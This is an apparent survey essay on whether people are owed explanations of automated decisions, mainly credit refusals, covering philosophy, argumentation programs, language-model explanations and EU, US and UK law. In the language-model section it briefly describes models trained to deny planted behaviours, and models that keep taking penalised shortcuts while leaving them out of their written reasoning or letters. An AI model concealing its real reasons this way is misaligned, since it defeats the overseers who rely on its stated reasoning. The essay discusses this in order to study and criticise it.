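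Even the first piece of information may be unavailable, because it is uncertain whether anyone can reliably identify the factors that made a difference in a very complex model. Taylor's deeper objection is that such a system has no reasons to give, so asking it for them is like asking a cloud why it rained on somebody. A right to explanation would also require banks, hospitals and social media companies to disclose far more about automated decisions than anyone ever demanded of bank managers or actuaries.

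Taylor therefore recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. In 2020, when the pandemic stopped examinations in the UK, a calculation that used schools' expected results gave lower grades to pupils from underperforming schools. Critics could object to that result without knowing anyone's reasons. Taylor compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what men think.

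One reply is that the bank has reasons even if its software doesn't. Taylor answers that companies usually keep their reasons secret too. But a company can end its secrecy, and Taylor grants that people could then reasonably ask for its reasons. So secrecy seems to be a better argument for requiring disclosure than for rejecting the right. However, if a network relies on a pattern that nobody chose, such as a link between email providers and repayment, the bank can truthfully say only that the pattern predicts well. Whether prediction is a good enough reason is a dispute about norms, which the bank can at least have publicly.

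Judging outcomes is also harder than measuring a model's accuracy, because in many settings a person makes the final decision. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) collects evidence that people use accurate advice badly. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) asked participants whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Participants without help were right 55.5% of the time. Those advised by a system that was 86% accurate were right only 53.9% of the time, because they kept their own first answer in 72% of disagreements. Dell'Acqua (2022) found the opposite problem among 181 recruiters, who did worse with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort.

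Buijsman infers, on thin evidence, that people who care only about outcomes should want explanations too. He concedes that attributions and counterfactuals have made little or no difference to people's decisions in experiments, and he relies mainly on a few studies whose explanations were designed for the task. His practical advice doesn't depend on those studies. He recommends giving software a role that lets the person who decides explain the decision without referring to the model. For example, a bank might use an opaque model to flag files that look inconsistent and have a loan officer decide each application using published criteria.

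Outcomes for a population are also poor evidence about one person's case. If a credit bureau's mix-ups affect 20 out of 10,000 applicants, the bank's overall approval and default rates will hardly move, and an audit of those rates will miss the mix-ups. Huang and Grote object more generally that the critics' alternatives leave the individual with nothing to do but hope that somebody else finds the problem.

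### Whether people need the right, and whether they could use it

In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Karlan and Kugelberg go further than Taylor. They consider a right to have a particular decision explained, a right to an explanation of the whole system, and a right based on public reason, the idea that institutions must justify their rules in terms all citizens could accept. They argue that in most cases such a right is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from it. They also object that supporters of such a right demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar policies elsewhere.

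The last objection has little force against Vredenburgh, whose argument also covers human bureaucracies. The mix-up in the loan applicant's file supports Karlan and Kugelberg, because a copy of the file would have revealed the mistake without any explanation. But suppose the late payment was hers, and she missed the date because her own bank's payment system had broken down. Her file is then correct, and to object she has to know that the payment counted against her and that it was treated as a sign of unreliability, which in this case it isn't. As Buijsman argues, people can accept all the facts behind a decision and still dispute the reasoning, but only if they know what it was.

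Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right. Their objection is weaker than it seems, because nobody can tell beforehand which applicants will need an explanation, and people have a right to appeal against a criminal conviction even though most convictions are sound. Rarity does matter for cost, since a bank would have to explain many correct refusals to expose a few bad ones.

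Cordasco and Véliz raise a different objection. They accept the interest in self-advocacy but doubt that it can support a general right to an explanation. An explanation serves self-advocacy only if it is true and other people can check it. They argue that insisting on such explanations makes some decisions worse, because the criteria for those decisions emerge only as they are made. That could well apply to an employer looking for an original designer, but it is less worrying for a bank, which knows in advance that it wants borrowers who repay. Cordasco and Véliz still think that people are sometimes owed a full explanation on grounds of legality, fairness or trust.

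A true explanation doesn't help someone who can't understand it. Huang and Grote attribute this objection to Grote and Paulo (2025), who argue that interpreting algorithmic explanations correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, which laypeople can't be assumed to have. Grote and Paulo would rather have independent institutions establish that a model is safe, much as they do for medicines.

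Vredenburgh answers the objection by proposing experts whom people can consult for free. When Indiana automated decisions about welfare, people received notices that cited a "failure to cooperate", but they could no longer phone a caseworker to learn which document or signature was missing. A caseworker who sees many files can also notice patterns that no single applicant could. This solution works only where somebody pays for the caseworkers. Counterfactuals are a cheaper answer, because people learn as children to reason about what might have been, but an applicant who understands a counterfactual still may not know whether the rule behind it is reasonable.

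The comparison with medicine also doesn't address individual cases. A regulator can establish that a drug is safe and effective for most people, but a doctor still has to ask whether a particular patient is allergic to it. Similarly, certifying a credit model would not help an applicant whose file contains somebody else's debts.

### Justifying a decision without explaining the model

In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) criticize the tools that produce explanations. They call post hoc explanations "insincere-by-design" because the tool produces an account after the decision that may not match how the model reached it. LIME, for example, fits a new linear model for each applicant, so two applicants refused by the same model can receive quite different accounts of it. Babic and Cohen conclude that such explanations are poor guides to action, often fail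 to reveal the actual reasons for a decision, and give people no basis for blame.

The charge is fair when the model is complicated and the reader doesn't know where the approximation stops holding, but it doesn't apply to every post hoc method. On the bank's linear model, for example, LIME returns the real weights. A counterfactual is a statement about the model itself, and anybody with access can check it by entering the altered values. "Insincere" is also an odd word for a system that has no motives to conceal. The stronger complaint is that even a perfectly accurate attribution gives only a cause of the decision. Babic and Cohen prefer simple, interpretable models where these are good enough. Where simple models are not good enough, they want designers to face the loss of accuracy openly.

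With Savulescu, they have since proposed that decisions should instead be *justifiable*. Babic and colleagues count a decision as justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical case for how it distributes expected benefits and harms, or for the process behind it. They think people can trust a reliable and justifiable model without understanding it. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain, and patients trust it because of the trials and institutions behind it.

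Babic and colleagues' main analogy is an appeal court, where the judge assesses whether the reasons in the written judgment are sound rather than trying to discover what went on in the trial judge's mind. They apply the same approach to a patient, Tom, who wants to know why an algorithm placed him low in the queue for a kidney. A list of feature weights would not help him much. A proper answer would compare his need, his chance of surviving the operation and the years he could expect to gain with those of other patients, and show that his race played no part.

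To illustrate a failed justification, they imagine a queue of 100 people in which the first fifty places go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the last fifty to black patients in their twenties who are in good health. Tom, who is black, is number 57. This result would be hard to defend, which is clear without inspecting the model. A justification can also fail gradually. A hospital might treat the sickest flu patients first and find that it turns away black patients four times as often as white ones. The rule may still be justified if the white patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's tests miss illness more often in black patients.

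The cause of a decision can matter to someone challenging it, even when there are good reasons for the decision. This suggests that it is too simple to argue, as Muralidharan and Savulescu do, that people who want decisions they can challenge should pursue justifiable AI and that pursuing transparent AI would be a mistake. Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that a bribe would matter to an appeal judge, however good the written reasons were. Similarly, if an employer rejected somebody because of her race, a good reason it thinks of afterwards doesn't make the rejection lawful or fair. Even the claim that Tom's race played no part is a claim about causes, and somebody has to test it on the model.

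A justification also depends on facts about the person. "Late payers default more often" may be an excellent reason for a rule, but rejecting the loan applicant would still be a mistake if they had paid on time. The proposal is therefore strongest where people agree on the facts but dispute the rule, and weakest where they suspect that the stated rule isn't the one in use.

### Programs that argue from stated norms

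Babic and colleagues want people to produce the justifications, because facts alone cannot determine which moral principle should prevail and a majority can be wrong. Some researchers have nevertheless built programs that handle reasons directly, such as Henin and Le Métayer's Algocate. As Buijsman describes their framework, the person affected by a decision can ask why it was made and also propose a different boundary between approval and refusal, which the system compares with the one in use to determine which is better overall.

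The loan applicant might propose that the bank ignore a single missed payment if the person has paid on time ever since. The bank could apply both rules to past loans and count how many more good borrowers and defaulters the new rule would admit. Buijsman doubts that this works for an opaque model, because nobody knows exactly where its boundary lies or how the proposal differs from it. The bank could still compare the two rules' decisions case by case, but this would show only which rule does better, not what was wrong with the reasoning in the disputed case. The bank also has no repayment records for the people it refused, whom the new rule would mostly affect.

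Comparing the rules also requires a standard, which somebody has to supply before the program can apply it. "Better overall" could mean more profit, fewer wrongful refusals or a smaller gap between groups, and these can favour different rules.

Computational argumentation, a branch of AI, goes further and represents a dispute as a set of arguments, some of which attack others. Take four arguments about the loan:

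- $a$: Refuse the loan, because the score of 10 is below the threshold.
- $b$: The score is wrong, because the late payment is not hers.
- $c$: The late payment is hers, because the credit bureau lists it under her name and year of birth.
- $d$: Name and year of birth don't identify her, because the account belongs to an address where she has never lived.

Here $b$ attacks $a$, $c$ attacks $b$, and $d$ attacks $c$. A cautious program accepts an argument only if it has already accepted something that defeats each of its attackers. For a set of accepted arguments $S$, let

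$$F(S) = \{x : \text{every attacker of } x \text{ is attacked by some member of } S\}$$

The program starts with nothing and applies $F$ until the result stops changing:

$$F(\varnothing) = \{d\}, \qquad F(\{d\}) = \{b, d\}, \qquad F(\{b, d\}) = \{b, d\}$$

Nothing attacks $d$, so the program accepts it. Since $d$ defeats $c$, the program also accepts $b$, which defeats the argument for refusal. Without the evidence about the address, the program would have accepted $c$, rejected $b$, and upheld the refusal. The applicant can see which argument she has to answer.

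If this argumentation program makes the decision, the reasons it gives are also the causes, because a different set of arguments would produce a different result. If a neural network makes the decision and the program only produces arguments afterwards, changing those arguments would not change the result, so the program may construct a good case for a refusal that the network reached in some other way.

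The drawback is that somebody must give the program a complete statement of the norms in advance, including which facts count, which exceptions defeat a rule, and which norm takes priority when two conflict. If the bank's engineers forgot to state that a wrong record defeats a low score, $b$ would not attack $a$, and the program would accept both that the record was wrong and that the bank should refuse. When two arguments attack each other and no other argument settles the conflict, this cautious method accepts neither until somebody supplies a priority. A bank could list its rules for credit scoring, but terms such as "fair" or "reasonable" leave room for cases that nobody foresaw. Somebody must also check the facts, because the program cannot find out on its own where the applicant has lived.

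### Reasons written by language models

A language model doesn't need such a list. It can read a loan application, recommend a refusal and write a letter that gives the reason. The letter might say that a recent missed payment indicates a higher risk of default, which is the sort of normative explanation that an attribution lacks. But the model has learned to write text that resembles good explanations, so the missed payment may not be what produced the refusal. Researchers call a written reason *faithful* if it describes what produced the decision.

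An engineer can test this by changing the file and running the model again. Suppose a bank has refused 100 applicants, and every refusal letter cites a missed payment. The engineer deletes the missed payment from each file, and the model still refuses 90 of the applicants. The engineer then restores the missed payments and changes only the postcodes, and the model approves 60. The postcode evidently affected many of the decisions, although none of the letters mentioned it.

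The 90 refusals are harder to interpret. An applicant might have had two problems, each enough for a refusal, so deleting one changed nothing even though the model had used both. The engineer should also delete facts in combination and look at how the probability of refusal changes, not just the final answer. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so he should run each version of the file several times.

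The debugging experiments with planted rules and behaviours show that a model's stated reasons depend on how its developers trained it. Some of Zhong and colleagues' models had learned to state their true rule, while Sheshadri and colleagues' models had learned to deny what they were doing. Both groups knew the true answer because they had planted it, but a bank that buys a language model has no known answer to compare with the model's stated reasons.

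Training can also accidentally make written reasons less informative. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text to see how the model reached its result. Suppose a developer wants a model to stop taking shortcuts, which produce a result without doing the task as intended, and penalises it whenever its written reasoning mentions one. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them. In both cases the text no longer mentions shortcuts, so the developer cannot tell from it whether the model still takes them.

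A bank could easily make the same mistake with its letters. If it trained a model to write letters that never mention postcodes, the model might keep using postcodes but cite missed payments instead. The letters would look better to a compliance officer but be less useful to anyone investigating discrimination.

Unfaithful reasons can still be useful. Buijsman cites an experiment by Spatola (2024) in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Those who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and they kept relying on it when its answers got worse. An explanation of a puzzle's solution is useful if the steps are valid, whatever happened inside the chatbot, because the reader can check them. A loan applicant can also check some of the reasons she is given. If the bank's letter cites a missed payment that isn't hers, she can dispute it, and she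 can ask for a new decision if the bank has promised to reconsider whenever a stated reason is false.

She can't check from the letter whether the missed payment was the real cause. If a SHAP attribution shows that her postcode lowered her score by ten points, she learns something about the model but not why a postcode should count, and she can ask the bank for its reason. If the letter instead gives a good reason that had no influence on the decision, she may not realize there is anything to question. To detect this, someone has to change her postcode and run the model again, which only the bank can do unless it gives her or an examiner access.

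## Accountability and the legal duty to explain

*Accountability* is a relationship in which somebody must answer for their conduct to a body that can question them, judge the answers and impose consequences. This definition follows one that the political scientist Mark Bovens proposed in 2007. For example, a bank is accountable to a regulator that can ask whether an applicant's postcode affected her refusal, test the answer on the model and fine the bank if the answer is false. The bank then has to be more careful than if it only had to convince the applicant, since it could send her any plausible letter.

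To describe an accountability relationship fully, one has to say who answers to whom, about what, by what standard and with what consequence. If the applicant complains to a data protection authority in the EU, the bank answers to the authority about its use of her data. The standard is the GDPR, and the bank risks a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

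Explaining a model is only part of accountability. A bank's engineer may explain its model perfectly to his colleagues, but that does not make the bank accountable if nobody outside the bank can question him. A regulator can hold the bank responsible even for using a model that nobody can explain.

It can be hard to establish who should answer for an automated decision. In the loan case, a credit bureau reported the late payment, the bank chose the threshold, and a third company might have built the model. Górski points out that each may know little about the others' work, for technical reasons or because of trade secrets.

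### A notice and a file

The applicant needs a notice about her own case, while a regulator needs a file about the whole system.

| | Notice to the applicant | File for the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | One refusal | The model, its data and thousands of decisions |
| Typical contents | The data used, the main factors, how to object | Design choices, test results, error rates for different groups, logs |
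| Language | Short and plain | As long and technical as necessary |
| Trade secrets | Usually left out | Included, under a duty of confidentiality |
| What the reader can do | Correct the data, object, complain or sue | Order changes, stop the system or impose a fine |

Neither document can replace the other. If the notice wrongly listed a missed payment, the applicant would recognize the error, but a regulator reading it would see nothing wrong. The file might record that the credit bureau matches late payments to people by name and year of birth. That should worry a regulator, but it would not tell the applicant whether the bureau had confused her with somebody else.

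Article 5 of the EU's GDPR requires organisations to be able to show that they comply with its principles. Article 35 requires them to write an impact assessment before they use software to evaluate people systematically and base significant decisions on the results. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires technical documentation and automatic logs for systems it classes as high-risk. Górski notes that the Act also gives supervisory authorities a way to access the source code. Applicants have no general right to see any of this material.

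### What the GDPR entitles people to know

A duty to explain can require disclosing the causes of a decision or the reasons for it. It can also require disclosing the *data*, meaning the entries about a person that the system used, or the *criteria*, meaning the factors it uses for everybody and perhaps their weights.

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR apply when an organisation collects someone's data directly or obtains it from elsewhere. If the organisation makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, it must tell the person so and give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the likely consequences. The organisation has not yet made a decision about the person, so it can describe only its criteria. The survey *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also describes the two articles as covering the system's general logic.

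Article 15 contains the same phrase about the logic involved, but people can use this article after a decision has been made. It also entitles them to a copy of their data. The bank normally has one month to reply to a request.

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the bank relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the applicant express her point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene, but the article does not mention an explanation.

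Only Recital 71 lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that guide the interpretation of the law but do not create duties by themselves. Some scholars concluded that lawmakers had deliberately kept this right out of the binding text, and that people could therefore demand only a general description of the system. Others replied that nobody can contest a decision without understanding it, so the right to contest must include a right to an explanation. France and Hungary wrote a right to explanation into national law, according to *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025).

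The word "solely" caused a second dispute. A credit bureau could argue that it only calculated a score, and a bank could argue that its staff made the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. But a bank whose loan officers really weigh the score against other evidence may still fall outside Article 22.

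### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The Court of Justice addressed what an explanation must contain on 27 February 2025, in a case about a phone contract costing 10 euros a month. An Austrian operator had refused the contract to a customer, identified as CK, because an automated assessment found her credit standing insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such assessments, had carried it out.

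CK wanted to know how the company had assessed her. According to Advocate General Richard de la Tour's (2024) opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the information the company gave her showed a particularly high credit rating, but the profile behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay even 10 euros a month.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of its assessment. The company appealed, and in October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken the GDPR, because it had neither explained the logic nor properly justified its failure to do so. The ruling was final, but CK still got no explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already told her enough. She challenged that decision before Vienna's Administrative Court, which therefore had to determine what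 the company had to tell her.

That court appointed an expert, who said the company should give CK the data about her, the factors calculated from them and any weights. It should also give her the mathematical formula and explain every value in it and how each entry became a value. So that she could check all this, the company should give her the details, without anonymising them, of at least 25 other people it had scored at about the same time by the same rule.

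The last item would have revealed strangers' finances to CK. The company also refused to disclose more because its algorithm was a trade secret, and an Austrian law generally barred access to information that would reveal such secrets. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the GDPR.

Richard de la Tour advised that CK had a genuine right to an explanation, and that its content should depend on its purpose. The explanation had to let her understand the result well enough to challenge it, and check that the stated method and criteria had led to that result. This check mattered because the company had already given her information that did not match her profile. He did not think the company had to give her an algorithm she could not understand.

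The Court largely agreed. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, reports that it recognised a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated decision works. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, summarises what this involves:

| Question | The Court's answer |
|---|---|
| What must the company explain? | The procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how |
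| What might help? | Telling her how far different data would have changed the result |
| What is not enough? | Merely handing over an algorithm |
| What if the information contains trade secrets or other people's data? | The company must give it to the authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see |
| Can national law exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake? | No, not as a general rule |

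CDBF adds that a detailed description of every step is also not enough, because the explanation must be concise and easy to understand. The Court of Justice only interprets the law, so it left it to the Vienna court to decide what CK should receive.

The first answer in the table would help the loan applicant most. If the bank has to explain which data it used and how, it has to mention the missed payment, and she will notice that it isn't hers. The second answer is less reliable, because a bank could satisfy it with the counterfactual about her income.

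Langenbucher and Bauer (2025), in *Explaining credit scores*, fear that companies will rely on the second answer. Only the company can compute the counterfactuals, and it can choose the ones that make its decision look most favourable. Without access to the model, neither the customer nor an independent expert can easily detect this. Langenbucher and Bauer recommend that a neutral body, probably a public one, examine the model, produce standardised explanations and send them to people on request.

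They also object to the Court's reason for withholding the formula, that consumers would not understand it. They argue that experts could simplify the formula for consumers or audit it. This objection is persuasive only where someone can actually audit the formula.

 

Anybody could audit the bank's three-feature formula. *Dun & Bradstreet*, a commentary from the Institute for Information Law in Amsterdam, calls the judgment a pyrrhic victory because the judgment gives people a right to an understandable explanation but excludes in-depth technical information and adds a burdensome procedure for weighing interests.

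The case also left part of the decision unexplained. Langenbucher and Bauer assume that the phone operator refused anyone whose score was below a fixed threshold, but the operator's decision was not part of the proceedings. The company that calculated the score had to explain it, but nobody had to explain why the operator required that score for a contract costing 10 euros a month.

Article 22 itself may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also make clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The member states agreed their position on the wider package of GDPR changes on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported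 the next day that they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission, so the amendments had not yet been adopted.

### Credit and high-risk systems in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), sets specific rules for consumer loans, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can demand a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. Applicants can also express their views and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

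This covers more cases than Article 22 of the GDPR, because the processing only has to be "involved". A bank cannot avoid the duty by having a loan officer make the final decision.

The directive also limits which facts a lender may consider. Górski quotes its requirement that the assessment use relevant and accurate information about a person's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. According to a European Parliament summary, lenders also may not treat social networks as an external source. A lender that scores applicants by their email provider would therefore have to argue that the choice of provider is information about their finances. An applicant can dispute this only if the explanation mentions the email provider.

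Article 86 of the AI Act creates a broader right to explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring and software that sorts job applications among the high-risk uses. Systems for critical infrastructure are also listed, but Article 86 excludes them.

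The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive displaces it for credit scoring. It should matter more to a job applicant when software ranks the candidates but a manager decides, because Article 22 of the GDPR might not apply. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, still expects the right to have limited practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and is secondary to the GDPR.

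It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems shortly before that date. The amended *Article 113* of the Act delays the first three sections of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment does not postpone.

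On a literal reading, the right has therefore applied since August 2026. A deployer could reply that the rule classifying these systems as high-risk is in Chapter III, so no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. But lawmakers listed the postponed parts and left this right out, which supports the literal reading. Even if that reading prevails, deployers may struggle to comply in the meantime, because lawmakers also postponed the rule that software makers must supply instructions for interpreting a system's output.

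The content of the explanation is also open to dispute. "The main elements of the decision" could mean only the factors that lowered a job applicant's ranking, or also the employer's grounds for using them. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. This demand is not legally binding, but it fits how the Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR.

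### Adverse action notices in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must normally notify the applicant within 30 days. The lender must either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough.

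The legal term for these is "reasons", but they are causes in the sense used here. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant, but must name the factor even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The loan applicant's notice might therefore cite her income and a late payment, without any argument that late payers default more often.

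The commentary also suggests two ways of selecting the factors when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just qualified. Compared with all applicants, the woman in the example loses ten points for income and ten for the missed payment, so both are principal reasons. Suppose people who only just qualify have an average income of 44, a debt of 12 and no missed payments, which gives a score of 20. Compared with them, she loses only four points for income but still ten for the missed payment. Both methods are lawful, although they rank the same factors differently.

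A complicated model does not excuse a lender from this duty. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for consumer finance, took that position in circulars published in 2022 and 2023. It warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check whether the approximation is accurate. It also said that lenders may not choose the closest reason on a standard checklist if that reason does not reflect the actual cause. The duty to give specific reasons does not depend on the circulars, because they interpret Regulation B.

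A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers the data behind a decision. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must name the bureau that supplied it and tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. The bureau generally has 30 days to investigate a dispute. These rules would probably help the woman in the example more than a counterfactual, because she can use them to go directly to the file that contains her namesake's late payment.

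Regulation B also generally requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, and the information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying the consumer of the decision. If a lender breaks the rules, the applicant can sue for damages and federal agencies can take action.

California has extended such duties beyond credit. The rules its privacy agency completed in September 2025 took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the parts on automated decisions. Those parts cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making about loans, housing, education, jobs and health care. A business must tell people about the system before using it and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. On request, it must explain how the system processed a person's information to produce an output about them, and how the business used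 that output. It does not have to reveal trade secrets.

These rules may matter more to job applicants than to borrowers, because California's privacy act exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law covers. Separate state rules on discrimination at work, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. A rejected candidate doesn't receive those records automatically, but they will still exist if the candidate complains or sues.

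### The United Kingdom's 2025 reform

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have had more freedom to make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, although strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. People can still ask for information about the logic involved, but British courts do not have to follow the Dun & Bradstreet judgment because the Court of Justice gave it after the UK left the EU.

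### Causes for the applicant, reasons for the regulator

The duties differ both in the information they require and in what people can do with it.

| Duty | Information required | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Criteria | Knowing about the system before a decision |
| GDPR, Article 15, as the Court interprets it | Data, criteria and causes | Contestation |
| GDPR, Article 22 | None, but a right to object and to human intervention | Contestation |
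| Consumer Credit Directive | Criteria and causes | Contestation |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and causes | Contestation |
| Regulation B | Causes | Contestation and recourse |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Data and causes | Correcting mistakes |
| California's privacy rules | Criteria and causes | Opting out and understanding a decision |
| UK reform | Notice of the decision, with data and criteria on request | Contestation |
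| GDPR, Articles 5 and 35 | Criteria and reasons | Accountability to a regulator |

Reasons appear clearly only in the last row. An impact assessment under Article 35 must cover whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, so the bank has to justify its system there. The applicant may never see that assessment, and is more likely to receive a list of causes.

The EU's data protection authorities have tried to narrow this gap with recommendations, which State and colleagues quote. The authorities suggest that an organisation tell people why a category of data is relevant and how it built their profile, including any statistics. In their example, a bank that relies on a credit score should be able to explain the score and the reasons for it. These are recommendations for good practice, so a bank that ignores them does not automatically break the law.

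Górski wants the courts to go further and interpret "explanation" as including a justification. In his view, a bank should set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, and connect them with an argument. He argues that a bank should not merely report what a credit bureau's software decided, just as a judge's ruling cannot merely report that an expert witness decided the matter.

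This would give the applicant something to contest, but the law's wording only partly supports it. The Consumer Credit Directive refers to the logic of the processing and its effects on the decision, which a bank could describe without justifying them. The applicant would still need the data and causes that the Court of Justice requires.

### How legal experts judge the explanations

Software developers often present explanation methods as a way to comply with these laws. To find out whether legal experts agree, State and colleagues showed them explanations of decisions on credit applications. The explanations included SHAP values and contrastive explanations, which compare the applicant with a similar case that had a different outcome. Nine experts completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews.

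The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on legality were mixed, and State and colleagues could not say that any single method complied with the GDPR. The experts were more inclined to consider an explanation lawful if it helped people exercise their rights. They also discussed the conflict of interest that arises when the organisation defending a decision supplies the explanation.

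Nine people chosen for their expertise cannot represent the legal profession, and the study considered only the GDPR. But its participants worked on AI and law, so ordinary applicants would probably find the same explanations at least as hard to understand. Górski reports similar reactions from earlier studies he took part in. Lawyers shown text with the most influential fragments highlighted were unsure how to interpret them, and tax lawyers found technical explanations quite unlike the arguments they normally work with.

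*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* traces this gap between law and technology to a 2017 article by Edwards and Veale. An attribution may describe the model correctly and still not help anyone to object, challenge the outcome or have wrong data corrected, and in that case it does not count as meaningful. A better approximation of the model would not solve this problem.

Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, studied how explanation and contestation are connected in the public sector. They interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation for about 90 minutes each. The experts sorted 40 cards with actions such as "Requesting new decisions" into categories they devised, and commented on a map of the research literature. They also considered a real system used by CAF, the French family benefits agency, and gave advice about it to both the agency and an invented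 claimant whom the system had flagged for fraud.

CAF's system estimates the likelihood of welfare fraud in 13 million households and flags about 100,000 of them a year for detailed investigation. It uses logistic regression, an inherently interpretable model, but civil society organisations still publicly alleged in October 2024 that it discriminated against marginalised groups and was ineffective.

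From the interviews, Schmude and colleagues distinguished descriptive explainability, which concerns how a system works, from normative explainability, which concerns whether its use is justified. They also distinguished court challenges from those made through other channels, and individual challenges from group ones. A flagged claimant might need only a descriptive explanation to find a wrong entry in her file and ask the agency to correct it. A group that objects to how CAF selects households needs the agency's justification for its method and figures on who gets flagged.

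Several bodies have to turn the legal text into such procedures, and the study found friction between them. Lawmakers set general principles, while public agencies, standards organisations and developers decide what those principles mean in practice, and it is often unclear who is responsible for interpreting them. The experts also warned that explanation and contestation are ineffective if the policy behind a system is flawed. If CAF's policy unfairly directs investigations at poor households, a clear notice and a quick appeal may help one family, but the agency will keep selecting others in the same way.

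## Why partial explanations are weak evidence for courts and regulators

A court or regulator that wants to know why a bank refused a loan usually has to ask the bank. The bank chooses the method that produces the explanation, runs it on its own computers and decides which results to send. Bordt and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations are therefore poor evidence in a dispute, even if everything in them is true. Their argument rests on five claims:

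1. The organisation that explains a decision and the person who disputes it have opposed interests.
2. For a complicated model, many different explanations of the same decision are equally defensible.
3. There is no one correct explanation to measure them against.
4. The recipient cannot check an explanation without querying the model, which means entering data and seeing the result.
5. An examiner who can query the model learns more by testing it directly than by studying the explanation.

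If all five explanations are right, the bank can choose the one that suits it best, and nobody can effectively object without access that would make the explanation unnecessary.

The bank's interests don't always conflict with the applicant's. If she would have repaid, the bank has lost a good customer, and it would gain from learning that the late payment was her namesake's. But admitting the mistake could lead to a claim for damages or awkward questions about other files. Bordt and colleagues add that people come to trust an expert whose explanations repeatedly prove right, which gives the expert a reason to be honest. An applicant who receives one explanation of one refusal has no such record to judge by. A regulator deals with the same bank for years, so the bank has more to lose by misleading it.

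The bank has plenty of choice even when it uses an explanation method honestly. Researchers have shown that a deployer can also manipulate explanations, but the argument doesn't depend on this.

### One refusal, many defensible explanations

Even with a three-feature model, the bank has some choice in how it explains the decision. SHAP compares the applicant with reference data, which so far has been the average of all applicants. Suppose the bank compares her with applicants from her own district instead. On average they have an income of 40, a debt of 5 and no missed payments, so they also score 30.

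| Feature | On the applicant's file | All applicants | Attribution | Applicants from her district | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 50 | −10 | 40 | 0 |
| Debt | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 | −10 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Score | 10 | 30 | −20 | 30 | −20 |

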